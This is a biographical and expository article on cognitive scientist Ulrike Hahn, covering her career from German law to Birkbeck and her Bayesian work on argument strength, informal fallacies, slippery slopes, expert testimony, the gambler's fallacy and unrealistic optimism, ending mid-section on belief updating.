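# Ulrike Hahn: her career and her research on argument, rationality and AI

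## From law in Bavaria to a chair at Birkbeck

Ulrike Hahn (born 1963) is a German cognitive scientist who studies how, and how well, people reason, judge and argue. She is a professor in the Department of Psychological Sciences at Birkbeck, University of London, and directs Birkbeck's Centre for Cognition, Computation and Modelling. As of June 2026, her staff page, *Prof Ulrike Hahn*, listed her as director and gave her research interests as human rationality, social networks and language. Her title varies between sources. The magazine Behavioral Scientist lists her as professor of computational modelling in its author note, *Ulrike Hahn*, while Birkbeck introduced her in 2013 as Professor of Psychology. Both titles fit, since she runs experiments and builds formal models.

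### Law, Edinburgh and Oxford

Hahn first qualified as a lawyer. German legal training has two state examinations with a period of practical work between them, and she passed both in Bavaria. Her curriculum vitae on the website of the Leopoldina, the German National Academy of Sciences, dates her practical period to 1989–92 and the second examination, in Munich, to 1993. It also gives 1993 for her master's degree in cognitive science and natural language at the University of Edinburgh. According to her profile at LMU Munich, she finished both examinations before she began the master's, so these dates would leave less than a year for the degree.

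She continued to work in law for a time, as a tutor at Edinburgh Law School in 1993–94 and as co-editor of a 1995 book on computing and law, *Informatics and the Foundations of Legal Reasoning*. In 1996 she completed her doctorate in experimental psychology at Oxford, with a thesis titled *Cases and Rules in Categorization*.

### The doctoral question

In *Similarity and rules*, Hahn and Chater (1998) worked out an answer to the question of whether people classify a new thing by applying a general rule or by comparing it with cases they remember. The article grew out of Hahn's dissertation. Her co-author, Nick Chater, was a psychologist at Warwick, where she had her first lectureship.

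Their example is an animal that is large, brown and furry, has teeth, and barks. A person who uses a rule has stored something like "if it barks and is furry, it is a dog", checks that the animal meets the condition, and concludes that it is a dog. A person who goes by similarity has stored past animals with their labels, and gives the new animal the label of the one it most resembles.

The difficulty is that each account can imitate the other. Working out how similar two things are is itself a procedure, and one can call any procedure a rule. In the other direction, take any rule R that assigns an output to every input, and define the dissimilarity D of two items like this:

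D(x, y) = 0 if R(x) = R(y), and D(x, y) = 1 otherwise.

Items that get the same output from the rule now count as similar and all others as dissimilar, so the rule has become a similarity judgement. If the two accounts differed in no other way, experiments to tell them apart would be futile.

Hahn and Chater argued that rules and similarity differ in how a person matches stored knowledge with a new item. A rule needs a strict match, so its condition either holds or doesn't, while similarity allows a partial match, which comes in degrees. A rule's condition is also more abstract than the item it applies to (a rule for dogs leaves out size and colour), whereas a remembered animal is about as detailed as the new one. Strict matching without abstraction would give only a memory bank, useful for exact repeats. Some prototype theories use partial matching to an abstraction, so that an item belongs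 to a category if it has enough of the core features.

They also required that the rule be in the person's head and affect what the person does. Motorists who obey traffic regulations do so because of what they know about them, whereas Newton's laws only describe the orbits of the planets.

Much of the psychological evidence was less conclusive by this standard than researchers had assumed. For instance, proof that people hold very abstract representations does not show that they use rules, because people can also compare abstract representations for similarity. Hahn and Chater suggested that psychologists stop pitting rules against similarity and study how the two interact within a single task. They pointed to law, where Anglo-American lawyers put more weight on past cases and continental lawyers put more on rules, but all western legal systems combine the two.

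In a companion article on the legal side, *Understanding Similarity*, Hahn and Chater (1998) argued that law suits this kind of research because lawyers reason openly and in words. Cases and statutes are texts, so psychologists do not have to guess at a crucial part of what the reasoner knows. The article also covered case-based reasoning, a branch of AI whose programs solve new problems by drawing on similar old ones. A legal program of this kind has to decide new cases as a lawyer would, so its designers, unlike those of a program for diagnosing engine faults, need an account of human legal judgement. An experiment on similarity can require a hundred or more pairwise judgements, and nobody can read that many full cases in a session, so Hahn and Chater cut theirs down to a few lines.

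The same article shows how her doctoral topic led to her later one. Hahn and Chater thought that similarity governs only which past cases a lawyer retrieves, and that the decision is a further step. They wanted to understand that step by drawing on the psychology of decision making and modelling "the nature and role of legal argument". Judgement and everyday argument later became Hahn's main subjects, but she remained interested in similarity. Birkbeck's publication list includes articles on rules and similarity from 2010 and 2017, and one on similarity in human and nonhuman apes from 2023.

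### Warwick, Cardiff and Mike Oaksford

Hahn lectured in psychology at the University of Warwick from 1996 to 1998, then moved to the School of Psychology at Cardiff University, where she stayed for 14 years. She became a professor there in 2009. (Leopoldina has the Cardiff lectureship running on until 2012 beside the chair, which is presumably a slip.)

At Cardiff she met Mike Oaksford, a psychologist known for applying probability theory to human reasoning, who later became her main collaborator on argument. In a first-person profile, *Mike Oaksford*, he recalls going to Edinburgh's Centre for Cognitive Science for a doctorate in 1985, to Bangor as a lecturer in 1989, to Warwick in 1994 and to Cardiff as professor of experimental psychology in 1996, so he left Warwick in the year Hahn arrived. In 2005 he moved to Birkbeck as professor and head of department. An author note at The Portobello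 Bookshop also gives 2005 as the end of his time in the Cardiff chair.

The two were colleagues at Cardiff from 1998 to 2005, and again at Birkbeck from 2012. Their earliest joint article on Birkbeck's list, on the argument from ignorance, appeared in 2004. Their long article on argument strength, meaning how far an argument should change a listener's degree of belief in its conclusion, came out in *Psychological Review* in 2007, when he was in London and she was still in Wales.

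### The Centre

Hahn has been at Birkbeck since 2012. The college launched the Centre in spring 2013, and she was its director by the time Birkbeck published *Professor Ulrike Hahn awarded the 2013 Kerstin Hesselgren Professorship*.

The Centre for Cognition, Computation and Modelling starts from the view that human cognition is a form of computation, with the brain as its hardware. Its purpose is to bring together people who use computer and mathematical models to study the mind, whatever kind of model they prefer. The Centre gives its main research areas, with names attached:

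- connectionist modelling, which uses networks of simple connected units, and development (Thomas, Mareschal);
- how people reason and argue, studied chiefly with Bayesian models (Hahn and Oaksford);
- cognitive architectures, or general designs for a mind (Davelaar, Cooper);
- perception and attention (M. Smith, T. J. Smith).

For its first eight years, Hahn directed the Centre while Oaksford headed the department that houses it, and both represented its work on reasoning. Oaksford stepped down as head in 2021 and is now an emeritus professor.

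The Centre also has a master's course in cognition and computation, and its doctoral students can have supervisors from computer science as well as psychology. It holds public seminars. In 2020–21 it invited speakers on social media and politics, including Ceren Budak of the University of Michigan on misinformation in two US presidential elections. In 2025 it ran a series on the cognitive science of generative AI.

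### Visiting posts in Lund, Munich and the Netherlands

Two awards in 2013 took Hahn abroad to work with philosophers. One was the Kerstin Hesselgren visiting professorship, named after Sweden's first female member of parliament. It goes once a year to an eminent woman in the humanities or social sciences, who must come from outside Sweden (Swedish Research Council, *Kerstin Hesselgren visiting professorship*, 2023). Hahn held it from 1 October 2013 to 31 March 2014, according to Lund University, which had never hosted a holder before. (The formal project dates in Lund's database are wider, January 2013 to December 2014.) She worked mainly with two groups in theoretical philosophy, one led by Ingar Brinck on social cognition and one led by Erik J. Olsson on how knowledge spreads, for example through social networks. Olsson later wrote several papers with her.

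Hahn also won a larger award, the Anneliese Maier Research Award. On 17 December 2013 the Alexander von Humboldt Foundation, which brings foreign researchers to Germany, chose her and seven others from 60 nominees in 17 countries. Each received 250,000 euros of German government money for joint work with colleagues in Germany, according to the foundation's *Die Anneliese Maier-Forschungspreisträger 2014 sind ausgewählt* (2013). The money could support a collaboration for up to five years, according to the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy's *Ulrike Hahn (Birkbeck College) receives Anneliese Maier-Research Award* (2013). Birkbeck and Leopoldina date the award to 2014, no doubt because the foundation called the winners its 2014 awardees and held the ceremony that autumn.

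LMU Munich had nominated her, and her host there was Stephan Hartmann, a professor in its faculty of philosophy. The Alexander von Humboldt Foundation expected her to make Munich's cognitive science and mathematical philosophy better known internationally, and to take part in a research programme called New Frameworks of Rationality. In 2015–16 she was a visiting professor at LMU's Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy. Hartmann co-authored papers with her in 2017 and 2020, and her Birkbeck page still lists the Munich centre among her affiliations.

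Hahn held another visiting post in 2022–23, as a fellow of a NIAS-Lorentz theme group in the Netherlands. The group wanted to design online tools that help citizens deliberate and reach agreement. According to NetIAS's *Ulrike Hahn*, her role was to find ways to test the group's algorithms and simulations on real people.

### Prizes and academies

Hahn has won two prizes for particular papers. She shared the earlier one, the 2011 Cognitive Section Prize, with Paul Warren, according to the list of past winners in the British Psychological Society's *Awards & Funding*. Warren is a vision scientist with a first degree in mathematics. He worked at Cardiff before moving to Manchester in August 2009, according to PADLab's *People*. The society gives the prize for published research on human cognition, but its list doesn't name a paper for 2011.

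The most likely candidate is Hahn and Warren's *Perceptions of randomness* (2009), which deals with the errors psychologists have long found in people's ideas about random sequences such as coin tosses. The only other joint articles by the two on Birkbeck's list up to 2011 are a reply to critics and a postscript to that reply, both from 2010. The date also fits, at least under the 2021 rules, which allowed papers from the prize year and the two years before it.

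In 2018, Hahn, Momme von Sydow and Christoph Merdes won the Cognitive Science Society's computational modelling prize in applied cognition for "How Communication Can Make Voters Choose Less Well". The society gives four of these 1,000-dollar prizes, one in each of four areas, for the best conference papers that use computational modelling (Cognitive Science Society, *Conference awards*). The paper uses an agent-based simulation, a computer model in which many simple simulated individuals interact, to study how communication can make a group less accurate when it votes on a matter of fact (Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy, *CogSci Computational Modelling Prize*, 2018).

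Hahn explained the reasoning behind it in Birkbeck's *Professor Ulrike Hahn wins prize for research into political accuracy*. Voters have always seemed ill-informed, so ignorance does not look like a good explanation for recent political surprises. The quality of a collective decision can also change when votes become more correlated, or when voters rely more on shared and less on private knowledge, even if no voter has become less competent.

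Hahn also became a fellow of the Association for Psychological Science and a member of the Leopoldina in 2015. Lund University gave her an honorary doctorate in 2017, and the Bavarian Academy of Sciences and Humanities made her a corresponding member in 2022. The months listed for honours on her Birkbeck page are not very reliable. The page dates seven of the eight to December, including the modelling prize, which the Munich centre had already reported on 6 August 2018.

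### Journals, students and a crisis initiative

Hahn was an action editor of *Psychonomic Bulletin & Review* from 2008 to 2012, handling submitted papers and their reviews. (Leopoldina calls the journal "Psychological Bulletin & Review", a mixture of two titles.) She was a consulting editor of *Psychological Review* in 2009–10 and joined its editorial board in 2015. LMU Munich also lists her on the senior editorial board of *Topics in Cognitive Science* and as an editor for two Frontiers journals, one in cognitive science and one in social psychology. In 2015 she sat on the programme committee of the first European Conference on Argumentation, in Lisbon, whose field is mainly outside psychology.

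Birkbeck lists three of her doctoral students as having finished since 2013–14, Igor Volzhanin, Jason Burton and Marko Tešić, and one current student, Kirsty Phillips. Of the four, Burton and Tešić recur in her later publications. She re-examined evidence with Burton that moral language spreads through online social networks, and studied with Tešić how explanations of an AI system's predictions affect lay users' beliefs.

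Hahn's Birkbeck page also lists, under spin-outs and social enterprises, an initiative to build the infrastructure that behavioural scientists would need for "rapid crisis knowledge management", which means collecting and sharing what they know quickly enough to be useful in an emergency. In 2023 she and 24 co-authors signed a related manifesto on science communication as a joint effort of many people.

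### Norms, descriptions and Bayes' rule

Leopoldina describes Hahn's research as a combination of normative and descriptive work. A normative theory says how people should reason, and a descriptive one says how they do. The norm she uses most is Bayesian updating, which means revising the probability of a claim in the light of new evidence by Bayes' rule:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

H is the claim (the hypothesis) and E is the evidence. P(H) is the probability of the claim before the evidence, and P(H | E) is its probability afterwards. P(E | H) is the probability of getting this evidence if the claim is true, and P(E) is the probability of getting it whether or not the claim is true.

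Suppose a judge thinks it 20 per cent likely that a car was speeding, and a witness then reports that it was. This witness would report speeding 80 per cent of the time if the car was speeding and 20 per cent of the time if it was not. The chance of a true report is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the chance of a false one is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. These are equal, so the judge should now think speeding 50 per cent likely. If the witness were equally likely to report speeding whether or not it happened, the figure should stay at 20 per cent. How much the report is worth depends on source reliability, meaning how likely the judge thinks the witness is to tell the truth.

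All of that is normative. How judges, jurors or newspaper readers actually use such a report is a descriptive question that requires an experiment.

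## Work with Mike Oaksford on what makes an argument strong

Textbooks on critical thinking list informal fallacies, types of argument that they call bad because of their content or use, not their logical form. A well-known one is the argument from ignorance, whose stock example is that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. Hardly anyone finds that convincing. But scientists also argue that a drug is safe because no one has found side effects, and that seems reasonable. Most fallacies have reasonable versions like this, and theorists of argument had long struggled to explain what separates them from the bad ones.

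Logical validity does not determine how strong an argument is. Most fallacies are invalid, but so are most good everyday arguments. The argument "God exists, because God exists" is valid, but it gives nobody a reason to believe that God exists.

In *A Bayesian approach to informal argument fallacies*, Hahn and Oaksford (2006) matched the argument from ignorance, the circular argument and the slippery slope each with widely accepted arguments of the same structure. They concluded that the problem with the textbook examples must therefore be their content. They developed this into a theory of argument strength, with experiments, in *The rationality of informal argumentation* (2007), published in *Psychological Review*.

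Oaksford had already taken a similar approach to the psychology of logical reasoning with Nick Chater. When psychologists asked people to test a rule, people chose evidence that could only confirm it, although logically they should have looked for counterexamples. Oaksford and Chater argued in 1994 that the confirming choice is the most informative if the rule concerns rare things, as "all ravens are black" does (most things are neither ravens nor black). In *Rational argument, rational inference* (2013), Hahn, Harris and Oaksford described the work on fallacies as extending this approach to a much wider range of arguments.

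### Prior belief and evidence

The theory uses Bayes' rule, this time with P(E) written out in full:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | ¬H) × P(¬H)]

H is again the claim and E is the evidence. ¬H means that the claim is false, so P(¬H) is 1 − P(H). The prior, P(H), is the listener's degree of belief in the claim before the argument, and the posterior, P(H | E), is the degree of belief the listener should have afterwards.

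So the result depends on the prior and on the ratio P(E | H) / P(E | ¬H), which measures how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If the ratio is 1, the evidence should not change anyone's mind. No evidence will move a listener whose prior is exactly 0 or 1.

In *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, Hahn and Oaksford (2006) distinguished how convinced a listener is after hearing an argument from how much the argument changed their belief. Someone who was already sure of a claim will still be sure after a useless argument for it. Two people with different priors can also end up with different opinions but still agree on which of two arguments is stronger, as long as they agree about the evidence.

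The probabilities here are degrees of belief, not frequencies. People argue about single events, such as whether Oswald killed Kennedy, for which there is no series of similar cases to count.

### The drug example

Take the argument "no test has shown the drug to be harmful, so it is safe". Suppose the listener gives safety a prior of 0.5, and the test catches 90 per cent of harmful drugs and wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe ones. A safe drug then has a 0.9 chance of a negative result and a harmful drug a 0.1 chance. After one negative result, belief in safety should be

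0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.90.

A second, independent negative result raises the probability that the drug is safe to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.99. If a test catches only 30 per cent of harmful drugs, a harmful drug has a 0.7 chance of passing. One negative result then gives only 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7), or about 0.56, although the argument is worded the same way in each case.

The weaker test also shows why "it is harmful, because a test found harm" is often a better argument than its negative counterpart. A positive result would raise belief in harm from 0.5 to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75, a much larger increase than the rise to 0.56 after a negative result.

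Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, gave the general condition. Let h be the prior probability that the drug is harmful, n the share of harmful drugs the test catches, and l the share of safe drugs it passes. The positive argument is stronger when

h² × (n − n²) > (1 − h)² × (l − l²).

With h at 0.5, this holds if l is greater than n and the two add up to more than 1. Oaksford and Hahn say that many clinical and psychological tests meet that condition. Most people doubt that any test would detect a ghost and think it unlikely that ghosts exist, so the argument about ghosts is about as weak as an argument can be.

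### Do people judge arguments this way?

To find out how people actually judge arguments, Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, ran a first experiment with short dialogues on two topics. They varied whether the argument was positive or negative, whether it rested on one test or 50, and how strongly the character hearing it already believed the claim. All three affected people's judgments in the direction the theory predicts. However, the wording was rather stilted, with characters saying things like "I weakly believe that this drug has no side effects", and the difference between one test and 50 was obvious.

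Hahn and colleagues therefore tried subtler materials on 73 students and staff at Cardiff. In one dialogue, Brenda tries to persuade Adam that privatising public transport is beneficial. Her source is either a non-governmental research body or a television interview with passers-by, and Adam is either "fairly convinced" already or only "sort of" believes it. Three other topics were used, including cloning, and each dialogue had a positive and a negative version. Participants rated how convinced Adam should now be, from 0 to 10.

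| What the experimenters varied | Higher mean rating | Lower mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Source reliability | 5.58 (more reliable) | 3.21 (less reliable) |
| Direction of the argument | 4.53 (positive) | 4.27 (negative) |
| Adam's prior belief | 4.47 (stronger) | 4.32 (weaker) |

All three differences were statistically significant, but a better source raised ratings by more than two points and a stronger prior by only 0.15. The small effect is unsurprising, since "fairly convinced" and "sort of believe" are close in meaning, but it is weak evidence that people take priors into account properly. Hahn and Oaksford fitted a Bayesian model to the same ratings in their 2007 article.

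One could object that the drug argument differs from the ghost argument, and that perhaps only the ghost argument is a true fallacy. The drug argument infers that there is no harm from a lack of evidence of harm, whereas the ghost argument infers that ghosts exist from a lack of proof that they don't. Hahn and colleagues replied with the example of a staff picnic whose organiser reports that Smith "hasn't said that he's not coming". If nobody has answered the invitation yet, this is no evidence that Smith is coming, but if everyone has answered, he is coming. The strength of the inference depends on how complete the records are, a property that computer scientists and philosophers call epistemic closure.

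They tested this on 72 students with arguments based on a library catalogue, a train timetable, hospital notes and newspaper archives. Across the four topics, the ghost-like form averaged 3.36 out of 10, which is low but clearly above zero. In the library case it averaged 6.16, against 4.0 for the ordinary negative form. Apparently people are fairly willing to conclude that a book is on the shelf because the catalogue does not list it as missing.

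### The dispute with rule-based theories

Many argumentation theorists explain fallacies differently. In the pragma-dialectical theory of Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, an argument is a move in a discussion that has rules, and a fallacy is a move that breaks one. One rule is that a speaker whose claim is challenged has to defend it. On this view, the believer in ghosts breaks that rule by shifting the burden of proof to the other side instead of giving a reason.

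Hahn and colleagues thought this names the fault without explaining it. Negative evidence is sometimes a good reason, and a speaker who offers a good reason has met the burden of proof. One must already know that the ghost believer's reason is weak to accuse them of shifting the burden, so the accusation can't explain the weakness. Rules of discussion don't explain either why arguments from ignorance differ in strength within the same kind of discussion.

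But Hahn and Oaksford never wanted to abolish the rules. A debater who shouts an opponent down does something wrong even with excellent evidence, and may prevent the best argument from being heard. Hahn, Harris and Oaksford called the two kinds of norm complementary, but admitted that the two camps still disagree about particular fallacies and about what the burden of proof is. Their reply is convincing when the evidence is at fault, but it doesn't refute the rule-based theory's account of bad behaviour. Van Eemeren and his colleagues have also run their own experiments on whether people accept their rules.

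### Circular arguments

A flat repetition such as "God exists, because God exists" is easy to deal with, because the premise is the conclusion and can't raise anyone's belief in it. Most real circular arguments are less direct. Hahn and Oaksford compared two of them:

- There must be a God, since we read so in the Bible, which is God's own word.
- Electrons exist, because we can see 3 cm tracks in a cloud chamber, and such tracks are signatures of electrons.

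Both arguments are circular, since the Bible can't be the word of God unless God exists, and tracks can't be signatures of electrons unless electrons exist. Yet physicists use arguments like the second one all the time for things they can't observe directly.

Hahn and Oaksford's solution was to treat the interpretation as uncertain too, which gives three levels: what people observe, how they interpret it, and the hypothesis. Suppose a physicist starts with a 0.5 probability that electrons exist, and expects such tracks 80 per cent of the time if they do but only 10 per cent of the time if they don't. Seeing the tracks should raise that probability to 0.40 / 0.45, or about 0.89. Many readers of the Bible can think of other explanations for its text, so they consider the text nearly as likely whether or not the hypothesis is true, and their belief in it should rise only slightly. On this theory,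 a reader with different assumptions should reach a different result.

They also used the electron example against a rival principle, Theophrastus' rule, which the philosophers Douglas Walton and John Pollock had defended. The rule ties the strength of a conclusion to the weakest link in the chain of argument. The claim "These tracks are signatures of electrons" implies that electrons exist, so it can't be more probable than their existence. Under the rule, looking into the cloud chamber could therefore never make anyone more confident that electrons exist. This is a neat objection, but the rule concerns chains of deductive steps, and its defenders could deny that the physicist's argument is such a chain.

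### Slippery slopes

A slippery slope argument opposes a step because it will lead to something worse. Its conclusion is about what to do, so Hahn and Oaksford added decision theory, in which the value of an action is the sum of the values (utilities) of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. A slope argument should therefore be strong if the bad outcome is likely and very bad. "Legalising cannabis will lead to more heroin use" is a stronger objection than "legalising cannabis will lead to more listening to reggae", even if both are equally likely. The argument that a ban on automatic weapons is the first step to communism should be weak because hardly anyone thinks communism would follow, even though many people would dread it.

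Adam Corner, a psychologist then at Cardiff, led the experiments. In *The Slippery Slope Argument*, Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2006) gave 60 psychology students four arguments each, on identity cards, voluntary euthanasia, newspaper deliveries to a shop, and postal deliveries to houses with vicious dogs. In the euthanasia story, the feared outcome was either "medical murder" or patients feeling that their lives were less worthwhile, and medical experts made it sound likely or unlikely. Students found the arguments more convincing when the outcome was more likely and when it was worse.

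Decision theory also requires people to multiply an outcome's likelihood by its badness, so that likelihood matters more when the outcome is worse. Corner and colleagues did not find this effect, and suspected that they had too few participants. Their result is equally consistent with people simply adding likelihood and badness.

They then asked whether real slopes are slippery, which brought Hahn back to the subject of her doctorate. People who have accepted a borderline case into a category may accept the next one more readily because it is similar. A fictional Finnish government was awarding protected status to areas with unusually many large animal species. It had turned down areas with 114 and 149 species and approved areas with 224 and 259. Participants had to judge an area with 179 species, after hearing about one more area:

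- When the government had also approved an area with 194 species, 11 of 15 people said that the area with 179 should qualify.
- When the additional approved area had 218 species, none of 15 did.

Other participants read the same figures in a slippery slope argument, in which a housing association warned that protecting the first area would lead to protecting the area with 179 species. They rated the warning 4.0 out of 10 when the first area had 194 species and 2.6 when it had 218. So the argument was more convincing in the case where people did extend the category.

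In *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument*, Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011) confirmed the effect of probability and again found that slippery slope arguments are stronger when the two ends of the slope are similar enough for people to put them in one category. In a further experiment, participants' confidence in their own classifications predicted how strong they found the argument. This last result was a correlation, and it concerns only one way that a first step could lead to a further one. Corner and colleagues had mentioned another in 2006, which is that some voters might prefer compulsory identity cards to a costly half-measure without having changed their minds about anything.

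### Appeals to experts

Arguments from authority are also on the textbook lists of fallacies, although everyone has to rely on them. Walton gave each common type of argument a template, called an argumentation scheme, with critical questions attached. *Expert authority and ad verecundiam arguments* (2010) lists his questions about experts, which include how credible the expert is, whether the claim falls within the expert's field, whether the expert is personally trustworthy, and whether other experts agree. These questions are sensible, but answering them doesn't tell a listener how strongly to believe the claim.

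Hahn had worked on the role of the speaker with Corner and Adam Harris, who was also at Cardiff. In *Argument Content and Argument Source* (2009), Hahn, Harris and Corner pointed out that traditional approaches to evaluating arguments offered nothing on source reliability, while a Bayesian approach could include it. In *The Appeal to Expert Opinion* (2015), Harris, Hahn and colleagues then turned Walton's scheme into a Bayesian network, a diagram that links uncertain facts and gives probabilities for how each depends on the others. The network represents expertise and trustworthiness separately.

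A simplified case shows why it helps to separate an expert's knowledge from their honesty. If an honest expert who is right 90 per cent of the time says that a claim is true, the listener's belief in it should rise from 0.5 to 0.9. If the expert knows just as much but there is a 50 per cent chance that they have been paid to say so regardless, the statement has a probability of 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.55 if it is false, and belief should rise only to about 0.63.

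In two experiments, Harris and colleagues found that people's ratings of claims backed by an expert were broadly consistent with the network's predictions.

Jos Hornikx, a communication researcher, worked with Hahn to connect the two traditions more generally. They edited a special issue of *Thinking & Reasoning* on reasoning and argumentation in 2012, according to the CV that LMU hosts. In 2016 they published "A normative framework for argument quality: argumentation schemes with a Bayesian foundation", which extends the approach from fallacies to schemes. This makes Hahn's and Walton's approaches look more compatible, since people can use his questions to identify what to consider and then use probabilities to judge how much it matters.

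### Can a Bayesian model fit anything?

Critics of Bayesian models of the mind complain that a modeller can fit them to almost any result. If people are swayed by a poor argument, the modeller can always say that they had a high prior or trusted the source. The model that Hahn and Oaksford fitted in 2007 is partly open to this complaint, even though they limited the values it could take.

The best answer is to set the model's numbers before looking at people's judgements. Hahn, Harris and Oaksford described two experiments that did this. In the first, by Harris, Hsu and Madsen (2012), people read dialogues in which someone rejects a policy because Hitler had the same one, or a children's film because Hitler liked it. They rated how convincing this was, then estimated what share of good and of bad policies Hitler had been responsible for. Predictions from these estimates, with no adjustable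 parameters, accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in ratings between topics. However, there were only five topics, and because people gave their estimates after their ratings, they could have adjusted the estimates to match.

The other test, by Harris and Hahn (2009), is harder to fault in this way. In its scenario, police were looking for a body in a city, drawn as a map of 100 squares, and two or three imperfect witnesses had each marked an area where it might be. Participants saw what the police believed when the witnesses agreed completely, which indirectly told them how reliable the witnesses were. They then judged a map on which the areas only partly overlapped. The map fixed the probabilities, and the Bayesian model predicted 91 per cent of the variation in people's answers. The data could have favoured a model in which people simply average the reports, but that model did much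 worse.

Birkbeck's publication list also includes two articles on the wider controversy, Hahn's "The Bayesian boom: good thing or bad?" (2014) and Corner and Hahn's "Normative theories of argumentation: are some norms better than others?" (2013). The second title raises a separate difficulty, because even if people followed Bayes' rule perfectly, that would not show that they *ought* to.

In 2006, Hahn and Oaksford gave the standard argument for why beliefs should obey the rules of probability, which is based on bets. Suppose someone is 60 per cent sure that A hit B first and 50 per cent sure that B hit A first, when exactly one of these must be true. They should be willing to pay 6 dollars for a ticket worth 10 if it was A, and 5 dollars for a ticket worth 10 if it was B. Together the tickets cost 11 dollars and pay out exactly 10, so the buyer is certain to lose a dollar. Beliefs that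 obey the rules of probability can't be exploited in this way. This is a good reason to be consistent, but consistent beliefs can still be badly wrong.

### Open objections

Walton and the philosopher Robert Ennis objected that people rarely have exact numbers for their beliefs. Hahn and Oaksford answered that rough numbers will do, and that a five-step scale from "very unlikely" to "almost certain" is often enough. That seems right for everyday use.

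Hahn and Oaksford had more trouble explaining where priors come from. Suppose an urn holds white and coloured balls in unknown proportions, and half the coloured ones are red and half are blue. Someone who knows nothing else might give white a probability of 1/2 (white or coloured) or 1/3 (white, red or blue). Hahn and Oaksford replied that every formal model depends on how one describes the world, and that the choice of prior matters less as one draws more balls. But they accepted that many everyday arguments don't provide such a supply of evidence. In those cases two people can reason flawlessly and still disagree, and the theory offers no way to decide whose prior was better. They regarded this as a virtue, because it leaves room for legitimate disagreement.

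The theory also gives the right answer without explaining how people reach it. Hahn and colleagues acknowledged in 2005 that a detailed psychological account was still missing, and the work on similarity and slippery slopes supplies one for only part of the field. Hahn and Oaksford did not claim to have a complete theory of argument strength. They left open, for example, whether probability can fully capture what makes a reason relevant to a claim. The entry on rationality in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, which refers readers to a 2026 review by Hahn, still describes the norms of rationality as incomplete. It also warns that research on rationality relies overwhelmingly on participants from rich Western countries, and the students in Cardiff are an example.

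## Simulations and re-analyses of bias and group belief

In her work on argument, Hahn used probability theory to set a standard and then asked whether people met it. She has taken the same approach to errors that psychologists already considered well established. To call an answer biased, researchers have to know what an unbiased person would have answered in the same situation, which often takes a calculation or a simulation to find out. Hahn later asked whether people who each reason sensibly also form a group with accurate beliefs.

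### Coin tosses and the gambler's fallacy

After a coin lands heads three times in a row, many people feel that tails is due. This is the gambler's fallacy, an error because a fair coin lands tails half the time whatever came before. Hahn and Warren argued in 2009 that the error is more understandable given that people experience only a limited number of tosses and hold them in a short memory.

Any given four coin tosses are equally likely to produce HHHH or HHHT, where H is heads and T is tails, with a chance of 1 in 16 for each. But in a series of 20 tosses, HHHH does not appear about 52 per cent of the time, while HHHT is missing only about 25 per cent of the time.

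The reason is that HHHH can overlap with itself. Five heads in a row contain it twice and six contain it three times, whereas two HHHTs can never share a toss. Each sequence can start at 17 places in 20 tosses, so each appears 17/16 times on average. But the appearances of HHHH are clustered, so more series lack HHHH than lack HHHT. The average wait from the first toss is 30 tosses for HHHH and only 16 for HHHT.

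HHHT and HHHH are equally likely to appear in a series of four coin tosses, and almost equally likely in an extremely long series, where both are almost certain to turn up. People experience series of lengths between these extremes, so a person who notices whether a pattern has come up, but doesn't count how often, will have seen HHHT in more series than HHHH.

The gambler is still wrong, because once three heads have fallen, the next toss is equally likely to complete either run. Neither run is more likely to come first, since both begin with the same three heads.

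Hahn and Warren had supported their case with a betting game that looked much like the gambler's fallacy but had a winning strategy. Sun, Tweney and Wang (2010) objected that Hahn and Warren had not taken the context of the game into account. Hahn and Warren replied in *Why three heads are a better bet than four* (2010), where they ran the original game and showed that the strategy does win. A bet of the same general kind illustrates how this is possible. At even odds, a bet that HHHT will appear somewhere in the next 20 tosses wins about three times in four, while the same bet on HHHH loses slightly more often than it wins.

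Betting on a whole series is still different from betting on the next toss, and gamblers usually bet on the next toss. The game also can't show that people commit the fallacy *because of* the series they have seen. Testing that requires experiments, which Hahn and Warren ran with George Farmer in *Who "Believes" in the Gambler's Fallacy and Why?*.

Besides their work on randomness, Warren and Hahn also worked with Jarvstad and Rushton to compare decisions about physical movements with more deliberate choices. The title of their 2013 article, listed by Birkbeck, states that the different kinds of decision "seem equally good".

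### Are people too optimistic?

People tend to judge that bad events are less likely to happen to them than to the average person. Psychologists call this unrealistic optimism, because most people's risks can't be far below average. A typical questionnaire uses a scale from −3 (much less likely than average) through 0 (the same) to +3 (much more likely). If the mean answer is below zero, the group looks optimistic.

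Adam Harris, who also worked with Hahn on argument, led the critique of this method. *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (Harris and Hahn, 2011) showed that unbiased answers can produce the same pattern for purely statistical reasons, partly because many of the events are rare and the scale has a fixed end.

As an illustration, take 100 people and a disease that five of them will get, and suppose that everyone knows their own future. The average risk is 5 per cent. The 95 who will stay healthy have a risk of zero, slightly below average, so they correctly answer −1. The other five are certain to fall ill and correctly answer +3. The mean is

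(95 × (−1) + 5 × 3) / 100 = −0.8.

Everyone's answer is right, but the group looks optimistic because the scale stops at +3. In percentage points the differences cancel out, because 95 people are 5 points below the average and five are 95 points above it. If the 95 each answer −1, the five would each have to answer +19 for the answers to cancel as well.

Nobody knows their future this well, but a weaker version of the effect occurs whenever a few people have a high risk, most have a risk slightly below average, and people have some idea which group they are in.

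The effect depends on how rare an event is, not on whether people want it. For a rare piece of good luck, the same accurate people would again average −0.8, which would now look like pessimism. If people were motivated to see the future as bright, their answers about good events should shift the other way. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, searched for a motivational bias and did not find one. That is evidence against a strong bias, but it can't rule out a weak one.

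### Good news, bad news

A second method seemed to avoid the problem because it measures how people change their minds. In the standard task, which Tali Sharot and her colleagues introduced in 2011, people estimate their own risk of 80 unpleasant events, learn how common each event is, and estimate their risk again. They usually change their estimates more after good news than after bad.

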